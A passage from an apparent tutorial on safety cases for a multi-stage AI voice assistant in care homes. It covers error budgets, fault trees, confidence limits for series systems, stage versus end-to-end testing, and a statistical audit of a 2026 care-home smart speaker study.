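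The formula makes sense if εᵢ is 1 when stage i makes an error that matters and 0 when it doesn't. The expected sum is then the average number of errors per note, 0.151 in the running example. The chance of at least one error can't exceed that figure, however the errors overlap, so keeping the expected sum below δ is a valid but slightly strict requirement. Dehghani and colleagues don't calculate E for their prototype or give a value for δ, which someone still has to choose.

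### Setting an error budget

A sound budget starts from a limit on unsafe failures for the whole system and works back to the stages. Dong and colleagues set out a way to do this and applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables:

1. List what the system must not do, such as come too close to a cable.
2. Run a HAZOP study to find the deviations that could lead there. One was a vision model that misidentifies an object.
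3. Write out the chain of events from each cause to its consequence.
4. Join the chains into a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to the unwanted event.
5. Set a tolerable probability for that event and try out different failure rates for the components until the total fits. If a component can't meet its rate, retrain it or change the design.

A fault tree joins events with gates. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the next event, and for rare failures the probabilities roughly add. At an AND gate, all the failures must occur together, so the probabilities multiply, provided that each is conditional on the ones before it. A safeguard creates an AND gate, because harm then requires both the error and a failure to catch it.

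Suppose the care assistant checks each reminder against the resident's chart and also reads it back to the carer. The limit for Mrs Ali's reminders was one unsafe failure in a thousand, or 100 in 100,000. A budget might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Errors per 100,000 reminders | Share that escapes the checks | Unsafe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser outputs a wrong dose without a flag | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
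| Parser picks the wrong resident or time | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Scheduler loses or alters an entry | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Spoken reminder misstates the entry | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Service is down when a reminder is due | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Reserve for hand-off faults and anything unforeseen | | | 20 |
| Total | | | 100 |

The recogniser can make 200 times as many errors as the scheduler because two checks follow it. If 1% of its errors pass both checks, that might be because the chart check misses 5% of wrong doses and carers accept 20% of those. The 20% has to be measured on wrong doses that the chart check missed. These will tend to be plausible, such as the dose of another medicine on the same chart, and carers may accept them more often than a random wrong number.

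The table also allows the what-if calculations in the fifth step. If carers accept twice as many wrong read-backs as expected, the first two lines double and the total rises to 140. The supplier then has to reduce those errors or add another check, such as a screen that shows the chart entry. Making the database more reliable would lower the total by at most 10.

Dong and colleagues show how to build the tree in their case study but don't complete the calculation. They suggest basing the vehicle's overall target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but they give no number and warn that the data may not exist.

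### When the end-to-end result is worse than the prediction

Suppose the tester runs 400 representative cases from speech to spoken answer, and 312 of the answers are correct. That is a success rate of 0.78, with a Wilson interval of about 0.74 to 0.82. The predicted 0.856 is outside this range.

The measured end-to-end success rate is also below 0.849, the lowest figure that the four stage success rates allow under any pattern of overlap between errors. Related errors therefore can't explain why the measured rate is lower than the product of the stage rates. Repairs can't explain it either, since they make the end-to-end rate higher than the product.

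The prediction is itself an estimate, and the tester should allow for that. If the stages' tests used separate notes, the standard error of the product is approximately

product × √[Σ (1 − pᵢ)/(nᵢpᵢ)]

where nᵢ is the number of tests for stage i. With 1,000 tests of storage and 400 of each other stage, it is about 0.017. The standard error of the end-to-end rate is about 0.021, so the gap of 0.076 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.13. With only 100 tests of each other stage, the interval would just include zero, and chance alone could explain the gap.

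If chance is an unlikely explanation, either the stage tests don't represent real use or something goes wrong at a hand-off. To see where to look, the tester can use the log of the 400 runs to count how often each stage was right among the cases that were still right when they reached it. In this example, no case came out right after an earlier error.

| Stage | Predicted | In the 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
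| Recognition | 0.95 | 378 of 400 (0.945) |
| Parsing | 0.98 | 339 of 378 (0.897) |
| Storage | 0.999 | 339 of 339 (1.000) |
| Retrieval and answer | 0.92 | 312 of 339 (0.920) |

The shortfall is almost entirely in parsing. To find out why, the tester runs the parser again on human transcripts of the same 378 notes. If it gets about 98% right, the fault is in the hand-off from recogniser to parser. For example, the recogniser may write "15 mil" where the reference has "fifteen millilitres". Annotators accept this, but the parser misreads it. If the parser still gets about 90% right, the notes are harder than those in its original test.

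In that case, the tester can correct the prediction by reweighting the stage score. Suppose the parser gets 99% of notes with one request right and 90% of notes with several. If 10% of the notes in its test contained several requests, it would score 98%. If 40% of real notes do, its accuracy in use is 95.4%, and the prediction for the pipeline falls from 0.856 to 0.833. That explains less than a third of the gap, so the tester would have to look for other causes.

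In one example, Dong and colleagues tested a classifier of synthetic points on a square. They estimated its failure rate at 0.30% when they counted every region equally. Weighting each region by how often inputs fell there raised the estimate to 0.49%, because many of the errors were where inputs were most frequent.

An end-to-end result can also be better than predicted. If 95% of cases were correct, above the 92% ceiling, then either later stages repaired or hid some errors, or the end-to-end scoring was more lenient than the stage scoring. Close agreement is reassuring but doesn't rule out faults, because a hand-off fault that spoils 4% of cases and repairs that correct another 4% would leave the total unchanged. The tester should therefore compare the stages one by one even when the totals match.

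### Confidence in all the stages at once

A safety claim needs a lower limit on the success rate as well as an estimate. Multiplying four separate 95% lower limits doesn't give a 95% limit for the pipeline, because each has a 5% chance of being too high. Li makes the same point about two 90% limits from independent tests, which are guaranteed to both be correct only 81% of the time.

The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni split, which divides the allowed 5% among the stages. With four stages, each gets 1.25%, so the tester calculates a 98.75% lower limit for each. The table uses exact binomial limits.

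| Stage | Right | 98.75% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 380 of 400 | 0.920 |
| Parsing | 392 of 400 | 0.958 |
| Storage | 999 of 1,000 | 0.994 |
| Retrieval and answer | 368 of 400 | 0.884 |

The chance that any of the four lower limits is too high is at most 5%, so their product, 0.77, is a 95% lower limit for the whole chain. This holds even if the stages were tested on the same notes. If the four figures are overall rates and the overlap between the stages' failures is unknown, the tester subtracts the four possible shortfalls from 1 instead of multiplying the limits, which gives a lower limit of 0.76.

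Bonferroni limits are cautious because they suppose that every stage is as bad as its own data allow, all at the same time. Reliability engineers have long used a less wasteful method, named after Lindstrom and Madden, for systems that fail if any component fails. Michalowicz, in *Calculation of Lower Confidence Bounds on System Reliability*, describes it in a 1984 conference paper on weapon fuzes for the US Army. For the care assistant, the steps are:

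1. Multiply the observed success rates. The result is 0.856.
2. Take the smallest number of tests for any stage, which is 400.
3. Treat the whole chain as one component tested 400 times, with 0.856 × 400 = 342.3 successes and 57.7 failures.
4. Calculate the ordinary binomial lower limit for that component. At 95% confidence, it is about 0.82.

In Michalowicz's example, three components had 25, 50 and 63 tests and a combined success rate of 0.96. The method treats this as one failure in 25 tests, which gives a 90% lower confidence limit of 0.853.

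Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, justified the Lindstrom-Madden shortcut mathematically. They proved that its limit never exceeds the highest valid limit obtainable when the possible test results are ranked by the product of the success rates, and that the two are equal when the equivalent number of failures is a whole number. Their proof requires independent components, so a pipeline tester should use different notes for each stage, and each stage's rate should be the conditional rate in the chain rule. Repeated notes from the same carers also reduce the number of tests that the tester can count.

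The simplest case is when no test fails. Suppose the chain's true success rate is R and the least-tested stage had m tests. The chance that every stage passes all its tests is then at most Rᵐ, with equality when all the unreliability is in the least-tested stage. Setting Rᵐ to 0.05 gives the 95% lower limit for R. For four stages with 300 clean tests each, this limit is 0.05^(1/300), or 99.0%, while the Bonferroni product is 94.3%. The difference can be larger with less data. In Li's example of two components with six and eight clean tests, the 90% limit is 0.417 by Bonferroni and 0.681 by this method.

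When some tests fail, finding the highest valid limit usually takes a numerical search, and Li warns that stopping the search early can give a limit that is too high. The Lindstrom-Madden calculation needs no such search. Schuberg's free software *serieslcb* (2019) compares several methods for a given set of tests. Resampling can also give a limit. To keep that limit from being too optimistic, Leemis, in *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping*, assigns any component that passed all its tests a probability distribution that allows for some failures. The simulations in *Comparison of three methods for calculating lower confidence limits on system reliability* showed that no method is best for every system.

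None of these limits corrects for a flawed stage test. The Lindstrom-Madden limit of 0.82 is above the 0.78 that the pipeline achieved in the 400 runs. The calculation accounts for sampling error, but not for a parser that misreads "15 mil" if the parser's test didn't include that phrase.

### One score or several

A manager who has to approve the assistant may ask for a single score. Averaging the four stage scores gives 0.96, far above the 0.78 that users would experience. Averaging also lets a good result offset a bad one, but an excellent database does not help a resident whose dose the recogniser got wrong.

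Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue against such merging more generally. They write about machines such as self-driving cars and drones. In their view, formal proofs, test statistics, simulations, field observations and logs of safety interventions differ in strength and "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score". They want the safety argument to list what each piece of evidence depends on. A supplier that replaces one component could then redo only the affected evidence.

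The October 2026 paper also calls for each component to have a contract that states what it assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. A contract for the care assistant might say that the recogniser writes every dose as digits followed by one of six permitted units. Checking that guarantee against what the parser can read would have exposed the "15 mil" problem before any end-to-end test. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test these ideas. It says researchers still need to develop, among other things, a method for combining different kinds of evidence into a claim about the whole system.

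Their objection still allows some combined figures. The budget for Mrs Ali's reminders adds up failures of the same kind, unsafe failures per 100,000 reminders, and we need that sum to tell whether the assistant met its limit. The objection applies when someone averages a word error rate with an F1 score, or treats a proof about the database as "100%" and multiplies it by test scores. The proof and the scores measure different things, since the proof covers every input but only under its stated assumptions, while a test score covers a sample of inputs under real conditions.

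Although Dehghani and colleagues use a summed error term, their evaluation framework also has three separate outputs: scores for each stage, the reliability of the whole system, and properties that support trust, such as asking for clarification. A care home could similarly report one unsafe-failure rate for each serious hazard and list the other evidence beside it.

### How much to rely on each kind of test

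End-to-end tests are better suited than stage tests to be the main evidence. They measure the result that reaches the carer, and they include hand-off faults, repairs and related errors without requiring the tester to model them. The statistics are also simpler. Testing each stage as many times as the whole pipeline gives no stronger limit, since 300 clean tests of each of four stages support a limit of 99.0%, and so do 300 clean runs of the whole pipeline. Testing the database 100,000 times wouldn't raise that limit, because the least-tested stage determines it. Michalowicz recommended working out which components keep the limit low before testing begins, so that the money is spent on testing those.

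Testing stages separately takes far fewer tests than testing end to end when a failure requires two things to go wrong. Suppose a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2 reminders in 10,000 contain a wrong dose. End-to-end testing would take almost 15,000 runs without a failure. The tester could instead show that the recogniser gets fewer than 2% of doses wrong without a flag, and that the later checks miss fewer than 1% of wrong doses. If the 5% allowed chance of error is split equally between these two claims, this takes 183 recordings with no unflagged wrong doses and 368 planted errors that the checks all catch. The reduction in testing depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the recogniser's real ones.

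Stage tests can also show which component to repair. Testers can get this information with little extra work by counting each stage's results in the end-to-end log. This also tests the components inside the running system, as Chowdhury and D'Souza recommend.

A workable rule for using both is:

1. Calculate the prediction and its uncertainty from the stage tests, and write them down before running the end-to-end test.
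2. Run the end-to-end test on new cases in the proportions expected in use, and base the claim about ordinary performance on that result.
3. If the two disagree by more than chance would explain, make no claim that depends on the stage scores until somebody has found the cause.
4. If they agree, use the stage tests for hazards too rare to appear in the end-to-end sample, and check those claims with end-to-end runs in which the tester plants the error.
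5. When both kinds of test give a limit for the same failure, use the worse one in the safety case.

The fifth step stops a supplier from replacing a disappointing end-to-end result with a better figure calculated from stage-level results. It may be too strict, for instance when the end-to-end limit is worse only because the sample was small. The supplier can then run more end-to-end tests.

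## Judging a finished case: the care-home smart speaker study

People who judge a safety case usually didn't run its tests. They have to decide how far the reported percentages support its argument. The March 2026 care-home study by Dehghani and colleagues is good practice for this, because they set out a safety argument and published enough raw counts for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic.

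### The trials and the argument

Staff at two homes in Hull, NLG Care Home and Beverley Grange Nursing Home, spoke to the prototype under supervision, sometimes from a script and sometimes in their own words. The tests took place in ordinary staff areas with background noise and interruptions. The database held only synthetic or anonymised records, and nobody relied on the output to care for a resident. The 330 transcripts covered 11 categories of care, such as mobility and personal hygiene, with three residents in each category. Of these transcripts, 184 included a reminder request.

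The argument's top claim is that deploying the speaker does not pose unacceptable risk. It rests on five narrower claims, one for each source of risk: speech recognition, retrieval, robustness, explainability, and the combined work of parsing, database insertion and scheduling. The retrieval claim covers standard and paraphrased questions separately. Three measures are meant to support the last claim: how accurately notes enter the database, how often scheduling succeeds, and whether the parser avoids inventing content.

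Dehghani and colleagues compared three language models as parsers:

| | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right resident | 100% | 97.87% | 66.36% |
| Right care category | 100% | 97.87% | 67.88% |
| "Reminder recognition" | 89.09% | 71.19% | 58.15% |
| Right number of calendar entries | 84.65% | 55.68% | 55.68% |

GPT-5.2 detected all 184 reminders but also found 36 in notes that contained none.

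Much of this study is better than usual practice. The team gave confidence intervals for the accuracy rates, published the counts of missed and false reminders for every model, and deliberately put misleading wording into some transcripts. They described the retrieval results as indicative only, listed what they hadn't measured, and recommended that the speaker ask for confirmation before scheduling an uncertain reminder. Most of the problems below are visible only because the team published so much.

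### Redoing the reminder results

The "reminder recognition" row compares two different measures. GPT-5.2's 89.09% is accuracy, the share of all 330 transcripts that it classified correctly. The figures for LLaMA-3 and Qwen are recall, the share of the 184 real reminders that they detected. The published counts allow a like-for-like comparison:

| | Detected, of 184 | False, of 146 | Recall | Accuracy |
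|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 184 | 36 | 100% | 294/330 = 89.1% |
| LLaMA-3 | 131 | 0 | 71.2% | 277/330 = 83.9% |
| Qwen | 107 | 0 | 58.2% | 253/330 = 76.7% |

GPT-5.2 leads LLaMA-3 by 5 points on accuracy and 29 on recall, but the published row puts the lead at 18 points. GPT-5.2 is still the better choice for most homes. LLaMA-3 missed 53 reminders and GPT-5.2 invented 36, so LLaMA-3 would do less harm only if a false reminder were at least about one and a half times as bad as a missed one.

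The 89.1% understates the problem of false reminders. GPT-5.2 produced 36 of them from 146 notes without a request, a rate of 24.7%. In the test, where more than half the notes contained a request, five out of six reminders it reported were real. If only one note in ten contained a request in daily use, 1,000 notes would produce 100 real reminders and about 222 false ones, and carers would soon learn to ignore them. The true rate may be lower, because ordinary notes probably contain less misleading wording than the test did. The published figures can't show whether it is, because they don't separate the misleading transcripts from the rest.

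"No missed reminders" means only that GPT-5.2 detected that a reminder was present, not that it extracted the right task or time. Dehghani and colleagues mention in their discussion that some requests never reached the calendar because the extracted information was insufficient. Deferring those requests was safe only if the smart speaker notified the carer.

### Checking the intervals

The study reports an interval of 83.81% to 92.80% for GPT-5.2's result of 89.09% (294 out of 330). The Wilson formula gives 85.3% to 92.0%. The reported interval is about right for 184 cases, so somebody probably entered the wrong sample size. This error makes the result look slightly less certain than it is.

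The calendar result has a more serious problem, because no whole number of transcripts out of 184 gives 84.65%. 155 transcripts would give 84.24%, and 156 would give 84.78%. The figure of 55.68% is impossible for the same reason. This check is called the GRIM test, and *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) explains that it is valid only when the data are whole numbers and the reader knows the sample size. Here each transcript either has the right number of entries or doesn't, so the first condition holds, and the most likely explanation is that the sample size wasn't 184.

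The printed interval, 78.00% to 89.56%, also suggests that some cases are missing, because it fits about 150 cases rather than 184. The missing 34 or so may be requests that the speaker held back, since it added a reminder to the calendar only when its confidence was high enough, but this is a guess. If about 127 of the 150 had the right number of entries, the rate over all 184 would be between 69%, if every missing case failed, and 87.5%, if every one succeeded.

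LLaMA-3 and Qwen have identical calendar results, including the interval, although LLaMA-3 detected 24 more reminders. Their interval fits about 98 cases. Qwen's percentages for residents and categories also reappear unchanged in the calendar results. The intervals there fit 184 cases, but the percentages are possible only for the full 330. Another comparison scores the wording of 127 reminders from LLaMA-3 and 106 from Qwen, but the other counts are 131 and 107. Copying mistakes could explain all of this, and none of it suggests dishonesty. A home should still ask for the case-by-case results before relying on the calendar figure.

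### How much a perfect score proves

GPT-5.2 matched the right resident 330 times out of 330, and the arithmetic is sound apart from rounding. What that proves depends on the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how much better the evidence fits the claim than its opposite, the counterclaim. One measure they describe is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

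where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. A value near 1 means strong support, and a value near 0 means that the evidence hardly helps.

Suppose the claim is that the parser picks the wrong resident once in 1,000 notes. The chance of 330 clean results is then 0.999³³⁰, or 0.72. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance would be 0.036 and the measure would be 0.90. If the true rate were three in 1,000, the chance would be 0.37 and the measure only 0.32. The perfect score is therefore strong evidence against an error rate of one in 100, but it barely distinguishes a parser that meets a limit of one in 1,000 from one with three times that error rate. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgments such as "high" or "low" to calculated values, and a rough judgment would lead to the same conclusion here.

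The calculation also treats the transcripts as independent, which they weren't. If the test had 33 residents with ten transcripts each, and results for the same resident were as correlated as in the earlier examples (ρ = 0.1), the 330 transcripts would be equivalent to about 174 independent ones. The lower end of the interval would fall from 98.8% to 97.8%. If the same three residents appeared in all 11 categories, the transcripts would be equivalent to only about 28 independent ones, and the lower end would be 88%. Dehghani and colleagues don't state which design they used or how many staff spoke. They also don't state whether any residents had similar names, which matters because a parser can easily tell three very different surnames apart.

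### Five risks, unevenly covered

The argument covers five risks, but the evaluation has only four dimensions, and explainability isn't one of them. The evaluation therefore provides no evidence on whether a carer can find out why the speaker gave an answer.

The team includes speech recognition as a dimension but gives it no score. They logged which audio the device accepted and rejected, but report no word error rate, no error rate for names or doses, and no rejection rate. Their set-up lists 330 audio inputs and 330 parsed records, so either the device rejected nothing or the count leaves out whatever it rejected. A supplier can't fill this gap with the error rates that Carrick and colleagues measured on an earlier version, because those come from one person reading aloud in an office, who can't represent the staff of two care homes. The change of version is also a problem. In an example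 from Bloomfield and Rushby, evidence from a previous version has no value for the requirements that have since changed.

The team tested retrieval with five questions. They scored the speaker's responses by their average distance in meaning from reference answers. This kind of measure can miss a reversed instruction, and because it scores the response, it can't distinguish a failed search from a badly worded answer. With GPT-5.2, keyword search had the best average on one of the two distance measures, but the team generally preferred hybrid search when they read the results. They concluded that the speaker returned relevant records for "a majority" of the questions. If that means three out of five, the Wilson interval is 23% to 88%. They also planned to hide critical records among routine ones, as in the search for Mrs Ali's penicillin note, but reported no results from that test.

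The study provides some evidence of robustness, since the misleading wording had little effect on matching residents and categories. But the team acknowledge that they did not break down the results by accent, background noise or speech impairment.

The study's evidence on scheduling is the calendar result, which compares only the number of entries with the number of requests. The counts would match even if a request for two in the afternoon produced an entry for two in the morning. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of systems that act on speech, notes that a system can understand a request and issue a valid command, yet still change the wrong thing or report success without checking. A test of scheduling has to compare what each entry is for, who it concerns and when it sounds.

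The claim that the parser doesn't invent content is the weakest, because there is evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, as with the five retrieval questions, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. The 36 reminders that nobody asked for look like a rebutting defeater, unless the team define invented content in a way that excludes them.

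*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts weaknesses in published safety arguments into seven broad categories, and several of its labels fit the care-home study. Judging retrieval from five questions is a hasty generalisation. Printing the average distances to six decimal places is pseudo-precision. Leaving out word error rates omits key evidence, and counting calendar entries is an inadequate metric. The taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments, some of them about drones, and its creators warn that a fixed list can narrow a reviewer's search. For example, it has no heading for the study's use of two percentages with different denominators in one row.

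Two problems affect the whole argument. The first is that the top claim has no defined limits. The team give no values for their thresholds on total error and response time, so nobody can decide whether 36 false reminders are acceptable. The claim also doesn't specify which homes, staff or tasks it covers.

The other problem is a lack of independence. Six of the nine authors both developed and validated the speaker, and Connexin, the University of Hull's partner on the project, helped to fund it. That is normal for a prototype, but before a home relies on the speaker, someone else should run the tests, as Hawkins and colleagues' method requires for verification.

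### What the evidence supports

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case fails to establish its top claim if a significant doubt remains that nobody can remove or reduce. By that standard, the claim that deployment poses no unacceptable risk is unproven, though this doesn't mean that the speaker is dangerous.

The study supports the narrower claim that, in supervised trials with made-up records, this prototype with GPT-5.2 reliably assigned notes to the right resident and category, and that it detected reminder requests but with many false positives. These results justify a larger supervised trial in which a carer confirms every reminder and the home keeps its existing chart, but they don't justify unsupervised medication reminders.

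These tests would close the gaps:

| Claim | Evidence so far | Test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | No error rates | Errors in names, doses, times and negations, with and without a flag; false accepts and false rejects |
| Retrieval | Distances for five questions | Several hundred questions about planted critical records, half of them paraphrased, with the search and the answer scored separately |
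| Robustness | Some misleading wording | Results for each speaker, accent and noise level, with enough speakers in each group |
| Explainability | None | Carers trace answers back to the original note, including answers based on a planted error |
| Parsing and insertion | 330 of 330 residents and categories | Residents with similar names; doses and negation scored field by field; the six storage tests |
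| Scheduling | Number of entries | Resident, task, date and time of every entry, and whether the reminder sounded |
| Safe deferral | Prompts logged but not reported | Counts of right actions, safe deferrals, needless deferrals and unsafe failures; wrong read-backs planted for carers to catch |
| Delay and downtime | Not measured | The time within which 95% of replies arrive, and a month's record of outages |
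| The claims together | Calendar counts | New cases followed from a spoken note to a later spoken answer and a reminder that sounds |

The home doesn't need all of these before the next supervised trial. Field-by-field scoring of the calendar entries should come first, because it needs no new recordings if the team kept their logs, and because a reminder set for the wrong time is one of the most likely ways this speaker could hurt someone.

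### Recording a doubt

A reviewer's objections are easy to lose when the supplier sends a revised case. In the Defeater Cards format, Gohar and colleagues give each doubt its own record, organised by what, when, who, where, why and how. A card for the calendar result might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | The number of calendar entries may be right while their times are wrong. The reviewer found this by comparing the measure with the claim |
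| When | Review of the March 2026 results, with GPT-5.2 as the parser |
| Who | The home's clinical safety officer and a pharmacist |
| Where | The parser and scheduler; medication reminders only |
| Why | A dose at the wrong hour could cause serious harm, and no published result rules it out |
| How | Rescore the logged entries by date and time. Until then, a carer confirms each time on a screen |
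| Remaining risk | Carers may confirm without looking |
| Status | Open. Review again after any change of parser |

Gohar and colleagues also want reviewers to keep the objections they rejected, with their reasons for rejecting them. The next reviewer can then check whether a reason still holds, for example after the home admits a second Mrs Ali. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in only two case studies, so there is little evidence yet that the format improves reviews.

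### A checklist for auditing a case

1. Write out the top claim with its users, place, tasks, software version and limit on failures. If any of these is missing, ask for it before reading the results.
2. Find the evidence for every claim in the argument. Mark the claims that have none, and look for results elsewhere in the document that contradict a claim.
3. For each percentage, find the two numbers behind it and what input the stage received. Check that figures in the same row measure the same thing.
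4. Recalculate the percentages and intervals. Ask about any percentage that no whole number of cases could produce.
5. Account for every case, including rejected audio, deferred requests and crashed runs. Recalculate the result with all the missing cases counted as failures.
6. Check how many different speakers and residents the tests included, who wrote the reference outputs, and whether the testers also built the system.
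7. Ask how likely the same result would be if the claim were false.
8. Look for a test that runs from the original speech to the final action and checks what the system did.
9. Record each remaining doubt with its severity, the test that would settle it, and the person responsible. Then decide which uses the evidence supports today.
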